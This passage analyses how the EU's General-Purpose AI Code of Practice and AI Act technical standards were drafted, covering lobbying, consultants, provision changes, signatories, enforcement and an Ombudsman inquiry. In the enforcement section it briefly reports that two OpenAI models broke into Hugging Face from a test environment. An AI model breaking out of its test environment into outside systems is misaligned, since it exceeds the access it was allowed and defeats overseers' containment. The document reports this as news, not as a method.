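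The drafters worked fast, publishing the first draft on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, just under four weeks over Christmas and New Year for the second, and 19 days for the third. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. The drafters had three weeks to read the comments on the first draft and produce the second, and they admitted that they had mostly used the time to clarify and add detail. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

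About 1,000 people and organisations took part, but not on equal terms. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence in politics, investigated the process in early 2025. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, relies on interviews, several of them anonymous, and on confidential lobby papers.

Most participants attended large online plenaries and working group meetings. They submitted questions in advance through a polling website, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Insiders said that "controversial questions would sometimes be side-stepped". Participants could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council asked for a list of participants but never received one, so she wrote down the names on her screen to look for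 allies.

Model providers attended these meetings but also had separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the companies invited, nearly half, were from the US, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The campaign groups' sources said that the organisers had promised to share the minutes with other participants but did not. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One of these groups said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

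In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". It was right about the head count, since roughly 30 providers took part alongside about 350 other organisations. But nobody voted on the text, so numbers mattered less than the chance to explain a problem to the people writing it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain took a more generous view of the arrangement, calling it a compromise. The Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

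Companies also lobbied national governments, whose representatives on the AI Board would have to approve the Code. Google and Microsoft sent papers to member states, and the employers' federation BusinessEurope sent one to a Swedish ministry. These papers were not part of the public consultation, and outsiders know about them only because the campaign groups obtained copies.

### The consultants

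The Commission hired three firms to support the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). All three had links to companies that the Code would cover. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave the firm a partner award in late 2024, while Wavestone was working on the Code. Accenture, which sells services with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera. CEPS's corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

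According to the campaign groups' sources, the consultants organised meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. They did not write the Code. Handling the comments was their most important task, because drafters with three weeks to deal with 354 submissions would have had to depend on summaries, and a summary can leave out an argument without anyone noticing. The risk resembles the information capture that Wagner describes, except that here an intermediary would do the filtering.

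Nobody has shown that a summary was skewed, though comparing the summaries with the original comments would settle the question. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but might be politically problematic. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the Commission had not replied when the report came out. In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

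### Three provisions, draft by draft

The successive texts allow a better test of influence than a count of meetings.

| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | One of five risks that every signatory must assess | Optional | An example to draw on when listing possible risks, but not one of the four mandatory risks |
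| Copyright in datasets from third parties | Seek assurances, judge whether they are plausible, sample the data if needed | Make reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawler obeyed websites' instructions | No check; copyright law still applies |
| External evaluation before release | Only if the model may add risk or the company lacks expertise | Stronger requirement for independent assessment | Required, with two exceptions |

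#### Discrimination

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination as mandatory risks. Such discrimination could arise if, for instance, many lenders and employers built decision systems on the same biased model. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for discrimination to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. Under that draft, signatories had to consider discrimination only where they could reasonably foresee it, and to assess it further only if it was specific to a model's most advanced capabilities.

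The identical wording shows that two competitors had coordinated or had copied from a common source, but not that their request caused the change. The drafters said that risks on the optional list were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including data protection law and the Digital Services Act. The digital rights organisation CDT disputes this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The AI Act's main protections for fundamental rights cover finished AI systems, not the models inside them. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

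The legal dispute is over whether discrimination meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, which must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The companies had a reasonable argument that it does not, because small, old models can discriminate too. CDT replied that an explanatory recital in the Act names bias and discrimination among the risks, and that in one study larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it.

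Some evidence suggests that the drafters believed the narrow reading and did not just give in to it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement, published when the final text came out, in which those responsible for the chapter urged the Commission to make clear that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. By then they had no need to please the companies. But the companies' lawyers may have persuaded them months earlier, in the workshops whose minutes other participants never saw.

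The final text restored part of what the third draft had removed. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) leaves discrimination off its mandatory list of four risks. But non-discrimination is now among the examples that signatories must draw on when they compile their first list of possible risks, and they should treat discriminatory bias as one of the model tendencies that could be a source of risk. A company can still drop discrimination at the next step by finding that it is not specific to advanced capabilities.

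The final text has stricter rules on incident reports than the second draft. Under the second draft, from December 2024, signatories were to focus on finding incidents that were easier to identify, such as deaths and damage to infrastructure, and the examples did not include breaches of fundamental rights law. The final text requires a signatory to report such a breach within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.

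#### Datasets from third parties

AI companies gather some training data with their own web crawlers and get the rest from others. EU law lets them copy works to train AI if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the rights. The Code's second draft required a company acquiring a private dataset to make reasonable efforts to get assurances about its copyright status and to judge whether they were plausible. If it could not get good enough assurances, it had to examine the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents.

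If a broker offered a company ten million books, the second draft would have the company ask where they came from and, if the answer was poor, look at some of them. Under *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), the company would instead try to find out whether a crawler had followed robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Checking the broker's website could be enough. That check would miss books the broker had downloaded through a file-sharing network, because no crawler would have been involved. COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025) pointed out a similar gap in the rule on pirate websites, citing Meta's use of BitTorrent to obtain datasets that included many pirated books.

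Google and Microsoft had objected that the earlier measures would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law", which is a fair description of the effect. A writer who suspects that a company trained on her book has to prove it, usually without access to the data, whereas the second draft would have made the company check in advance. EANA, which represents European news agencies, called the third draft's version "significantly weakened". Bruegel (2025), an economics think tank, thought the draft's copyright rules were still unnecessarily restrictive, though it accepted that companies should not train on pirated content.

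Even the weaker check was gone by July. The final text of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) added a clause saying that copyright law still applies to content that third parties have scraped and signatories use for training. A company that trains on a pirated dataset can therefore still lose in court, but the Code doesn't commit it to check the dataset first. This is the clearest concession of the three. Article 53 requires companies to have a policy for complying with copyright law in general, as COMMUNIA noted, and makes no exception for data that someone else collected. Carpenter suggests the statute as a benchmark for the public interest, and by that benchmark the text moved away from the law and toward what the companies had asked for.

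Other parts of the copyright chapter became stricter. The third draft required signatories to make "reasonable efforts" to exclude pirate websites from their crawling. The final text requires them to exclude sites that courts or public authorities recognise as persistent infringers. It also requires them to build safeguards to prevent outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content, where the third draft required only reasonable efforts against repeated infringement.

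The drafts contradict one of the campaign groups' charges, that a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model had been replaced by a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output. Both drafts contained the ban, though the third exempted open-source models from it. A separate commitment, on stopping models from memorising protected works, had been weakened.

#### External evaluation

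The first draft proposed testing by outside experts before a company released a model with systemic risk. The second draft included a box explaining why the drafters had changed this measure. Providers had objected that few qualified evaluators existed, that testing might become a licensing requirement for selling models, and that it could be unnecessary and burdensome. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. As a compromise, the drafters required outside assessors only if a company could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself.

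The requirement for independent assessment became stricter, when it should have become even weaker if industry pressure had determined the text. CDT, which disliked most of the third draft, welcomed that draft's tougher version of the requirement. Under the final text, qualified outside evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies.

One exception covers a model that is no riskier than an existing "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and the company must know the reference model thoroughly, which usually means having built it. So if a new model does better on a test of dangerous biological knowledge than any of the company's accepted earlier models, outsiders must examine it. Under the second draft, the company could have used a rival's model already on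 sale as the reference.

The other exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The final text also defines independence more strictly. Evaluators may have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and the company may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. The company must give evaluators enough access and time, and the Code treats 20 business days as adequate for most risks.

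The Code still has two weaknesses. Any model on the market before July 2025 can serve as a safe reference even if it never went through the Code's process, unless there are other reasons to think its risks are unacceptable. The public will also see little of the results. The second draft encouraged companies to publish redacted versions of their risk reports, but the third draft and the final text require them to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

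### The reasons the drafters gave

The boxes in the second draft are valuable because they record which objections the drafters accepted and why. The first draft would have required a company's report to the AI Office to match the documents it used for its own release decisions. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before it began. The drafters dropped the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind the release decision. They did not identify the respondents, but the objection seems to have come from inside a company. It probably corrected a mistake in the draft, since discouraging staff from looking for risks would have made those risks harder to find.

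Other industry objections were too general to give drafters anything to correct. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, called the rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous" and objected to members of civil society leading the working groups.

The published reasons do not cover the final stage of drafting. Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, and the drafters then worked on the text in private for more than three months. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had shown the latest version only to a few leading US companies. Nemitz is a former Commission official and Oueslati works at a think tank, and both wanted a stronger Code. If they are right, only companies could comment on the version that dropped the dataset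 check. The drafters also made the rules on pirate websites and infringing output stricter during this stage, so the changes did not all favour the companies.

### The leverage of refusing to sign

Unlike a law, a voluntary code needs companies to sign it, so the large developers could threaten to refuse, a threat no other participant had. When Reporters Without Borders left the process, the drafting continued without it. If Google or OpenAI had left, the Commission would have had a code without some of the companies it was mainly meant for. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, so each refusal would remove a large share of them.

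One civil society participant told the campaign groups that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke", and that the drafters would therefore give them "enough to get them to sign". Meta's chief lobbyist said in February 2025, months before the Code was final, that the company would not sign it, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. That month Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

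The US government added to the pressure in April, when its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code (Euronews, 2025). Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the threat was more effective because some in the EU had come to treat American signatures as a measure of success. They also argue that some companies refused to sign in order to show support for the US government's position.

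Online platforms and advertisers wrote an earlier EU code, the Code of Practice on Disinformation, in 2018. A stronger version followed in 2022 after the Commission found shortcomings in the first. Twitter signed the code and then left in May 2023. The Commission could not prevent this, but within months the Digital Services Act placed binding duties on Twitter. The AI code's drafters cited the disinformation code as one of their models, though they did not let companies write the text.

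The AI Act also limits what a company gains by refusing to sign. A company that does not sign has to develop its own method of compliance and persuade the AI Office that it is as good as the Code's, which Nemitz and Oueslati expect to be costly. They add that the Commission could make the Code generally valid without any signatures, or write rules of its own. These options should have weakened the companies' bargaining position, but the AI Office could not fine a provider until August 2026. In early 2025, refusing to sign therefore had few short-term consequences for a company, while a code without signatories would have embarrassed the Commission immediately.

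### Who signed

The day after publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI said they were still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Google and OpenAI then signed. In April 2026 the Commission listed 28 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies that are unlikely to have systemic-risk duties.

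Meta, Apple, Hugging Face and large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the code. Apple and Hugging Face had both been invited to the provider workshops. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

The signatures have two possible explanations. The drafters may have weakened the text just enough to win over most large developers, or the developers may have exaggerated their objections and signed a code they could have accepted all along. Google signed a text with mandatory outside evaluation, which suggests at least some exaggeration. The concessions did not persuade Meta to sign. xAI's partial signature suggests that some companies found copyright harder to accept than safety testing, which matches BusinessEurope's comment to the Swedish ministry that copyright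 was the "make or break" chapter.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to correct problems and restrict a model's access to the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

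On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models have systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. He took the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the office is judging even companies that refused to sign against the Code, and refusing spares them less than they may have hoped.

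The office also opened complaint channels for the public, businesses that build on the models, and whistleblowers. The safety chapter's drafters had asked for a whistleblower channel in July 2025 because they thought existing legal protection was inadequate.

The first public criticism was that the office was too passive. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI has signed the Code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. These reports are not public, so Benifei's complaint doesn't establish whether OpenAI filed one.

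Enforcement also depends on staff who can judge what companies tell them. The safety chapter's drafters praised the AI Office's experts but warned that there were too few. They wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole, with higher pay and faster hiring to compete for specialists. They also wanted the Code reviewed regularly, for instance every two years, with input from independent experts.

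Signatories continue to have a role through a taskforce that the Commission runs for them. Its third meeting dealt with how companies should forecast dangerous capabilities and identify harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Companies know a lot about both subjects. But the boiler code dispute showed that a company can gain as much from the interpretation of a text as from its wording, and these discussions attract far less attention than the drafts did. Signatories can help to settle what a vague commitment requires, while the writers' associations and rights groups that fought over the drafts cannot sign the code and so have no automatic place on the taskforce.

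## European technical standards for the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, depend on harmonised standards. Companies can send their own staff to the committee that drafts these standards, which makes them co-authors. By contrast, independent experts wrote the EU's code for general-purpose AI, and companies could only advise them.

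The committee has a lot to decide because the Act is vague on some important points. Article 9, for example, requires providers to reduce a system's risks to an "acceptable" level without defining that level. Earlier harmonised standards covered matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory's early 2025 investigation of the committee, cites the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the AI Act is the first law to use such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights.

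### From request to presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission described how a standard gains legal effect:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act became law, and amended the request in 2025.
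2. A technical committee drafts the text. CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, had set up a joint one for AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC ratify it.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

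Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal of the European Union, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but few are likely to do so. For most high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside auditor reviews how it applied the standard before the product goes on sale. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

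According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission reportedly left out ETSI because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. ETSI also published the banks' variant of TLS.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice dealt with privately written standards that have legal force. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and confirm that final drafts comply before it cites them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law" and that the public interest requires the Commission to disclose them. The Court did not decide whether the public may also see the minutes, the agendas and the drafters' names.

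### What the drafters have to decide

The planned standard on bias, prEN 18283, shows how political a technical choice can be. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026, Tech Policy Press) gives the example of a hiring tool that sorts two groups of 100 applicants. Fifty people in the first group are qualified and 20 in the second, perhaps because of past discrimination.

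One definition of fairness is that the tool should recommend the same share of each group, say 30 people from each of two equal-sized groups. Another is that it should find the same share of the qualified people in each group. If 50 people are qualified in the first group and 20 in the second, a tool could satisfy both definitions by recommending half of the qualified people in each group and filling the remaining places with unqualified people. But then 25 of the 30 recommendations would be right in the first group and only 10 of 30 in the second, which violates a third definition, that recommendations should be equally reliable for both groups. When the groups differ in this way, no tool can satisfy all three definitions, so someone has to choose among them.

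The draft standard, which opened for public comment in October 2026, leaves that choice to the provider. The provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It must also choose and justify a measure of bias for each risk, and set its error tolerances before testing. These decisions go into a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing the system's effects in the real world.

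This flexibility is not necessarily a concession to companies, even though they would probably have asked for it. A single fairness measure for hiring, credit and policing would fit some of them badly, and fixing the tolerances in advance stops a provider from adjusting the target after a bad result. The weaker point is that, as Napolitano notes, only the provider and the authorities can see the profile, so a rejected applicant cannot find out which definition of fairness the tool used or how much error the provider accepted.

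The Commission will have to judge this draft too, using a checklist that requires standards to be clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices". Its reviewers will need to decide whether a choice that the provider justifies in a private file meets that condition.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles or whom colleagues described as members. It added a few from conference biographies and similar pages, and found 143 people in total.

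| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not in any of these groups | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four, not counting former employees.

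The campaigners' list of committee members is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Consultants seem more likely than civil servants to mention the committee online, because they win clients by advertising their expertise, though the campaigners saw no reason to expect such a bias. Several insiders thought the list looked accurate, but nobody could confirm every name.

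In March 2025 the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The Commission did not report how many members answered, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

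The two counts may not contradict each other. Industry's share of the campaigners' list is 55% if the 24 consultants count as industry and 38% if they count as independents. The same classification problem weakens American balance rules, and it is worse on JTC 21 because consultants there do not have to declare publicly who pays them.

### What the headcount leaves out

A headcount gives the same weight to someone who drafts clauses every week and someone who joins two calls a year. *Bias baked in* also draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standardisation, which indicate that a much smaller group does most of the work. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Civil society experts told the campaigners that they were very active in the working groups and had improved the protection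 of fundamental rights, so 13 active people could have more influence than their 9% share suggests.

Large companies can also make one opinion look like several. An expert with long experience in AI standardisation described people from seven countries raising their hands to make similar points, when they "all have the same line manager". Participants hear only a speaker's name and country. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, reported seeing an expert from one country defend a comment by someone from another country who worked for the same company. These accounts come from critics of the process, some of them anonymous, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

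The votes belong to the national bodies, each of which forms its position in a "mirror" committee at home. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. In the three countries whose lists the campaigners examined, industry held more than half of the seats:

- in France, civil society had 4% and academics and researchers 18%;
- in Britain, whose standards body still takes part despite Brexit, two of the 89 members came from civil society;
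- in the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but one JTC 21 member thought delegates could still exert influence through how they present it, for instance by abstaining in a way that encourages others to object. Microsoft also hosted a plenary meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. Hosting or sponsoring a meeting is evidence of access, but of little else.

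### The fight over quality management

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for building and checking their products. The European standard for these systems was the subject of a dispute. According to an expert who worked on both the international committee and JTC 21, American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text also edited the European one.

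The companies had a plausible argument. Agreements between the European and international bodies give priority to international standards that meet European legal requirements, and a company that sells worldwide saves money by following a single standard. But JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that the international standard covers an organisation and its processes, while the Act covers products. The ISO definition of risk is also based on what might stop an organisation from reaching its objectives, so a company could weigh a danger to people's rights against its own commercial opportunities, whereas the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

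The committee decided to go through the international standard line by line, keeping what fitted and replacing the rest with new text. The argument delayed the start of this work by more than a year. The Commission separately reviewed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for the Act because of these differences over risk and the purpose of the two management systems.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, as the first standard published in support of the Act. The consumer organisation ANEC worked on it from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory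 purposes*).

The companies did not get the text they wanted, even though one of them supplied the editor. The drafters and the Commission could check the proposed text against the Act. Companies may do better on questions where the Act sets no clear benchmark, such as how much bias is too much.

Companies also have an advantage in supplying the texts that European standards start from. A progress table from autumn 2024 showed that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. Seven of the international texts had a named editor, and six of those editors worked for companies. Civil society groups with seats at JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend the international committee, whose chair was a vice president of Huawei's research arm.

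### The case for the system

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal duties into technical requirements takes people who build AI systems, and that the companies that will use the standards have a legitimate interest in whether they work. It also points to several safeguards.

EU law gives four publicly funded organisations a role in standardisation, but none of them can vote on the standards. On average, the Commission pays ANEC, which represents consumers, €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, received €1.65 million. The total, about €4.2 million, covers all their European standards work, of which AI is a small part.

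Groups representing interests such as consumers and small businesses have some influence over the drafting. ANEC has experts in every working group. Small Business Standards runs the group that handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, although its members are companies too, and some of them will have to follow the standards. ECOS mostly monitors the work on AI. Other participants include the children's rights organisation 5Rights, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies.

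In January 2023 JTC 21 also created the task group on inclusiveness, on the initiative of ETUC and Small Business Standards. An ETUC representative chairs it. Its newsletter had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC answered the Ombudsman, but it can't report much about drafts. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body.

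The strongest safeguard is probably the Commission's own review. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explain what the law requires but do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft against the checklist the Commission will use for the final decision, and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission has sometimes used outside consultants for such reviews, but it is using its own staff for the AI standards. It confirmed that Ernst & Young, which had assessed earlier standards and has people on JTC 21, would take no part.

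This review is good at catching text that conflicts with the Act, as the quality management dispute showed. It does less on matters the Act does not address, because the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content once the text meets the legal requirements. The public enquiry comes after the committee has chosen its approach. By then, a consumer group can still object to a clause, but persuading the committee to start from a different approach is much harder.

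Participation also takes time and money. One non-profit expert told the campaigners that it took nine months to get access to the documents, and experts generally pay their own travel and hotel bills. The Commission's own evaluation of the system, published in June 2025, found that long procedures, cost and a shortage of specialist skills still hinder the funded organisations.

### Six late drafts and a smaller group

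The Commission wanted the standards finished in 2025. That October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026.

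There is a serious argument for speed, because without a standard each company has to work out for itself what the Act requires, which is hardest for small companies without a legal department. A large committee is also easy to delay. Some of the campaigners' interviewees suspected that large technology companies were deliberately delaying work at JTC 21 to keep the decisions at the international level, but nobody has produced evidence of intent. The dispute over quality management delayed the work by a year, and the experts who refused to adopt the international standard prolonged it as much as the companies that promoted it. The public probably gained from their refusal.

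The argument for consensus is that it gives people without votes some power. A trade union expert can't outvote a national delegation, but a working group that must resolve objections has to answer hers. A small group drawn from the most active experts is likely to favour organisations that can afford to be active. Its membership therefore matters more than the full committee's, but JTC 21's work is confidential, so outsiders can't easily check who joined.

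The bias standard will almost certainly miss its deadline, because it reached public comment only in October 2026 and still has to pass the remaining stages. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act that July and postponed them.

The delay therefore helped companies that would have preferred no duties, whether or not anyone planned it. It also spared other companies from having to comply without standards.

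### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission on 12 May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of one working group. On 28 August the Commission's digital department answered that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The campaigners did not ask it to reconsider. They had already complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July, separately from their complaint about the consultants on the general-purpose AI code.

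The complaint asked for public affiliations, a duty for consultants to disclose their clients, public minutes and a better balance of interests. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry, case 1974/2025/MIK, on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions. She also noted that the Commission's earlier claim not to be responsible for the standards bodies' process seemed hard to reconcile with the Court's case law.

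In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting, but it refused most of the requests on three grounds. First, it argued that *Public.Resource.Org* does not apply to drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. Second, it argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. Third, it argued that applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee would exclude the AI providers whose expertise the committee needs.

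The last objection does not apply to the main request, because publishing an engineer's employer excludes nobody. US balance rules depend on knowing who employs each participant. The commercial argument is also weaker for a list of affiliations than for draft texts, because nobody would buy the list instead of a standard.

The Commission's answer that it held no record of affiliations is plausible, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Five members of the AI Office unit can log in to the platform, so the officials who must monitor the work in detail could read the drafts without any official record of who employed the drafters. Knowing that a clause came from the company it would benefit would give them a reason to check it more carefully.

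The secrecy rule in CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct is narrower than campaigners suggested. *Bias baked in* quotes it as forbidding participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. As the Commission quotes it, the rule applies only to information missing from the official minutes, and only without the other person's consent. But the minutes are not public, and one participant felt unable to say even who was on the committee.

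By 30 April 2026, Anjinho was satisfied with much of the Commission's account of its monitoring. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she asked for talks on whether the Commission could legally require CEN and CENELEC to be more open. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of minutes and lists of participants.

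The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. The Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. The press release two days later was titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

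The Ombudsman's decision is good evidence that the Commission does its part. It is weaker evidence about capture inside the committee, because she supervises EU institutions and has no authority over private standards bodies. She also cannot compel the Commission to follow her suggestions.

### Who should write the contested standards

Yeung and Shaw argue that the Commission should write politically contested standards itself. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who has long taken part in European standardisation, told the campaigners that she saw some advantage in leaving technical details to standards bodies, but not in leaving them decisions about fundamental rights.

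Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can adopt common specifications, its own technical rules for use where standards are missing or deficient. In February 2026 it had no plans to use this power. It preferred to fill the gaps with guidance and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

Common specifications would make an accountable public body responsible for choices such as how much bias to tolerate. EU law on access to documents would also apply more directly, since the Commission would hold the drafts and comments. But companies would then lobby the Commission, as they did over the general-purpose AI code, and the AI Office was already short of specialists.

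It seems more practical for the Commission to decide only the few questions that are mainly about values and leave the test methods to JTC 21. Even if the Commission never uses its power to replace a weak text, knowing that it could gives the committee less reason to write one. The threat would be more credible if the Commission had the staff to carry it out.

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 regulation on European standardisation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that the proposal aims to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, and the text would clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. The proposal would also make it easier for smaller firms to participate, let other standards organisations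 contribute, and allow wider use of technical specifications written elsewhere.

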